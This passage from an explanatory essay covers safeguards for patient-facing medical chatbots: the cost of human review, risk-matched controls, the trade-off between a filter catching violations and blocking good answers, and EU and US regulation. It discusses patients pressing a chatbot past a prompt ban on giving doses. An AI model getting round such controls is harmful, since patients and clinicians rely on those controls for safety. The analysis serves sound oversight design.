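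Reviewing every reply also takes a lot of time. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 replies take 83 hours to review, and a violation rate of 0.1% would mean about ten violations among them. Trials with real patient messages give little sign that AI drafts save enough time to make up for this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to GPT-4's drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used.

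Patil and colleagues propose matching the controls to the risk. Software that recommends doses or decides how urgently a patient needs care should first run alongside normal care with nobody acting on its output, then go through prospective studies and, where feasible, randomised trials. Software that drafts letters for a clinician to edit needs less evidence. They also note that a clinician working with a model can do worse than the model alone, so a trial has to test the two together. The clinic could apply the same idea by sending only replies about medicines to a pharmacist and letting the chatbot answer questions about opening hours on its own.

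### When a control does more harm than good

Filters and reviewers also block or delay good answers, which can harm patients. In Weissman and colleagues' emergency scenarios, a filter that perfectly enforced the prompt would have removed the advice to give naloxone for an overdose.

The balance changes as models improve. Suppose a filter catches 80% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of good replies. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 replies.

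| Violation rate before filtering | Violations stopped | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 100 |

At a 2% violation rate, the filter is worthwhile unless blocking a good reply does more than 1.6 times as much harm as letting a violation through. At 0.1%, it is worthwhile only if letting a violation through does at least 12.5 times as much harm as blocking a good reply. A filter that made sense for a weak model can therefore do patients more harm than good once a better model replaces it. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise. Appealing to high stakes doesn't answer it, because the stakes can also be high when a good reply is blocked.

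The clinic can reduce the harm of a false alarm by having the filter replace a suspect reply with the pharmacist's phone number and an approved list of emergency signs. A patient then still gets help when the filter blocks a good answer. The clinic can also apply the filter only to replies about medicines, where violations are most likely. The fourth premise is easiest to defend for controls like these, which do little harm when they are wrong.

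### What European law requires

EU law requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to show that it manages the risks. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses that count as high-risk because they can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. These include scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and assisting in robotic surgery.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.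 The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026.

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that supports clinical decisions. The manufacturer will have to manage risks and data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide for human oversight, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It will also have to monitor the device after it goes on sale.

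The Medical Device Regulation already applies. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes the regulation's process for managing risk. The manufacturer defines the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It adds controls until it has reduced the risks as far as possible, and continues to monitor them once the device is in use.

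This process assumes that the manufacturer can specify the intended use in advance, which is difficult when users can type anything. Onitiu and colleagues imagine a model that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for cancer in an X-ray, and another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The second request puts the model to a new use that its manufacturer may never have assessed. Onitiu and colleagues recommend that manufacturers define the intended use by working backwards from the possible users, tasks and hazards.

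Under such rules, a system prompt that forbids a chatbot from giving doses would presumably count as one risk control, and the manufacturer would need evidence that it works. The manufacturer can easily foresee that patients will press the chatbot for a dose. If it relied on the prompt alone, it would therefore have to show that the prompt still works when they do, and explain why a further control would not reduce the risk.

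### Who wants stricter or lighter rules

The main European dispute is over whether medical devices should be subject to both AI law and device law. MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed, which represent manufacturers, wanted AI requirements to apply only through device law, to avoid duplicate assessments. Taylor Wessing notes that the European Parliament proposed a similar change but the final amendment left it out. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that conference speakers also wanted a simpler framework for health products, but warned against relying too heavily on AI.

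The manufacturers may still get much of what they asked for. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the Parliament would vote on the reforms in December.

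The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), warns that this could go largely unnoticed during the wider reform. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, as manufacturers do in avoiding duplicate tests. For a prompted chatbot, the case for the change depends largely on whether device law alone would require the same evidence about robustness and human oversight. If it would, a single assessment could save money without reducing safety.

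*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile of the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the US FDA should regulate consumer products such as ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI states that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design, its marketing and how the company knows people use it. The article argues that if a company knows users will seek diagnoses and builds nothing to prevent it, that omission is evidence of intended use.
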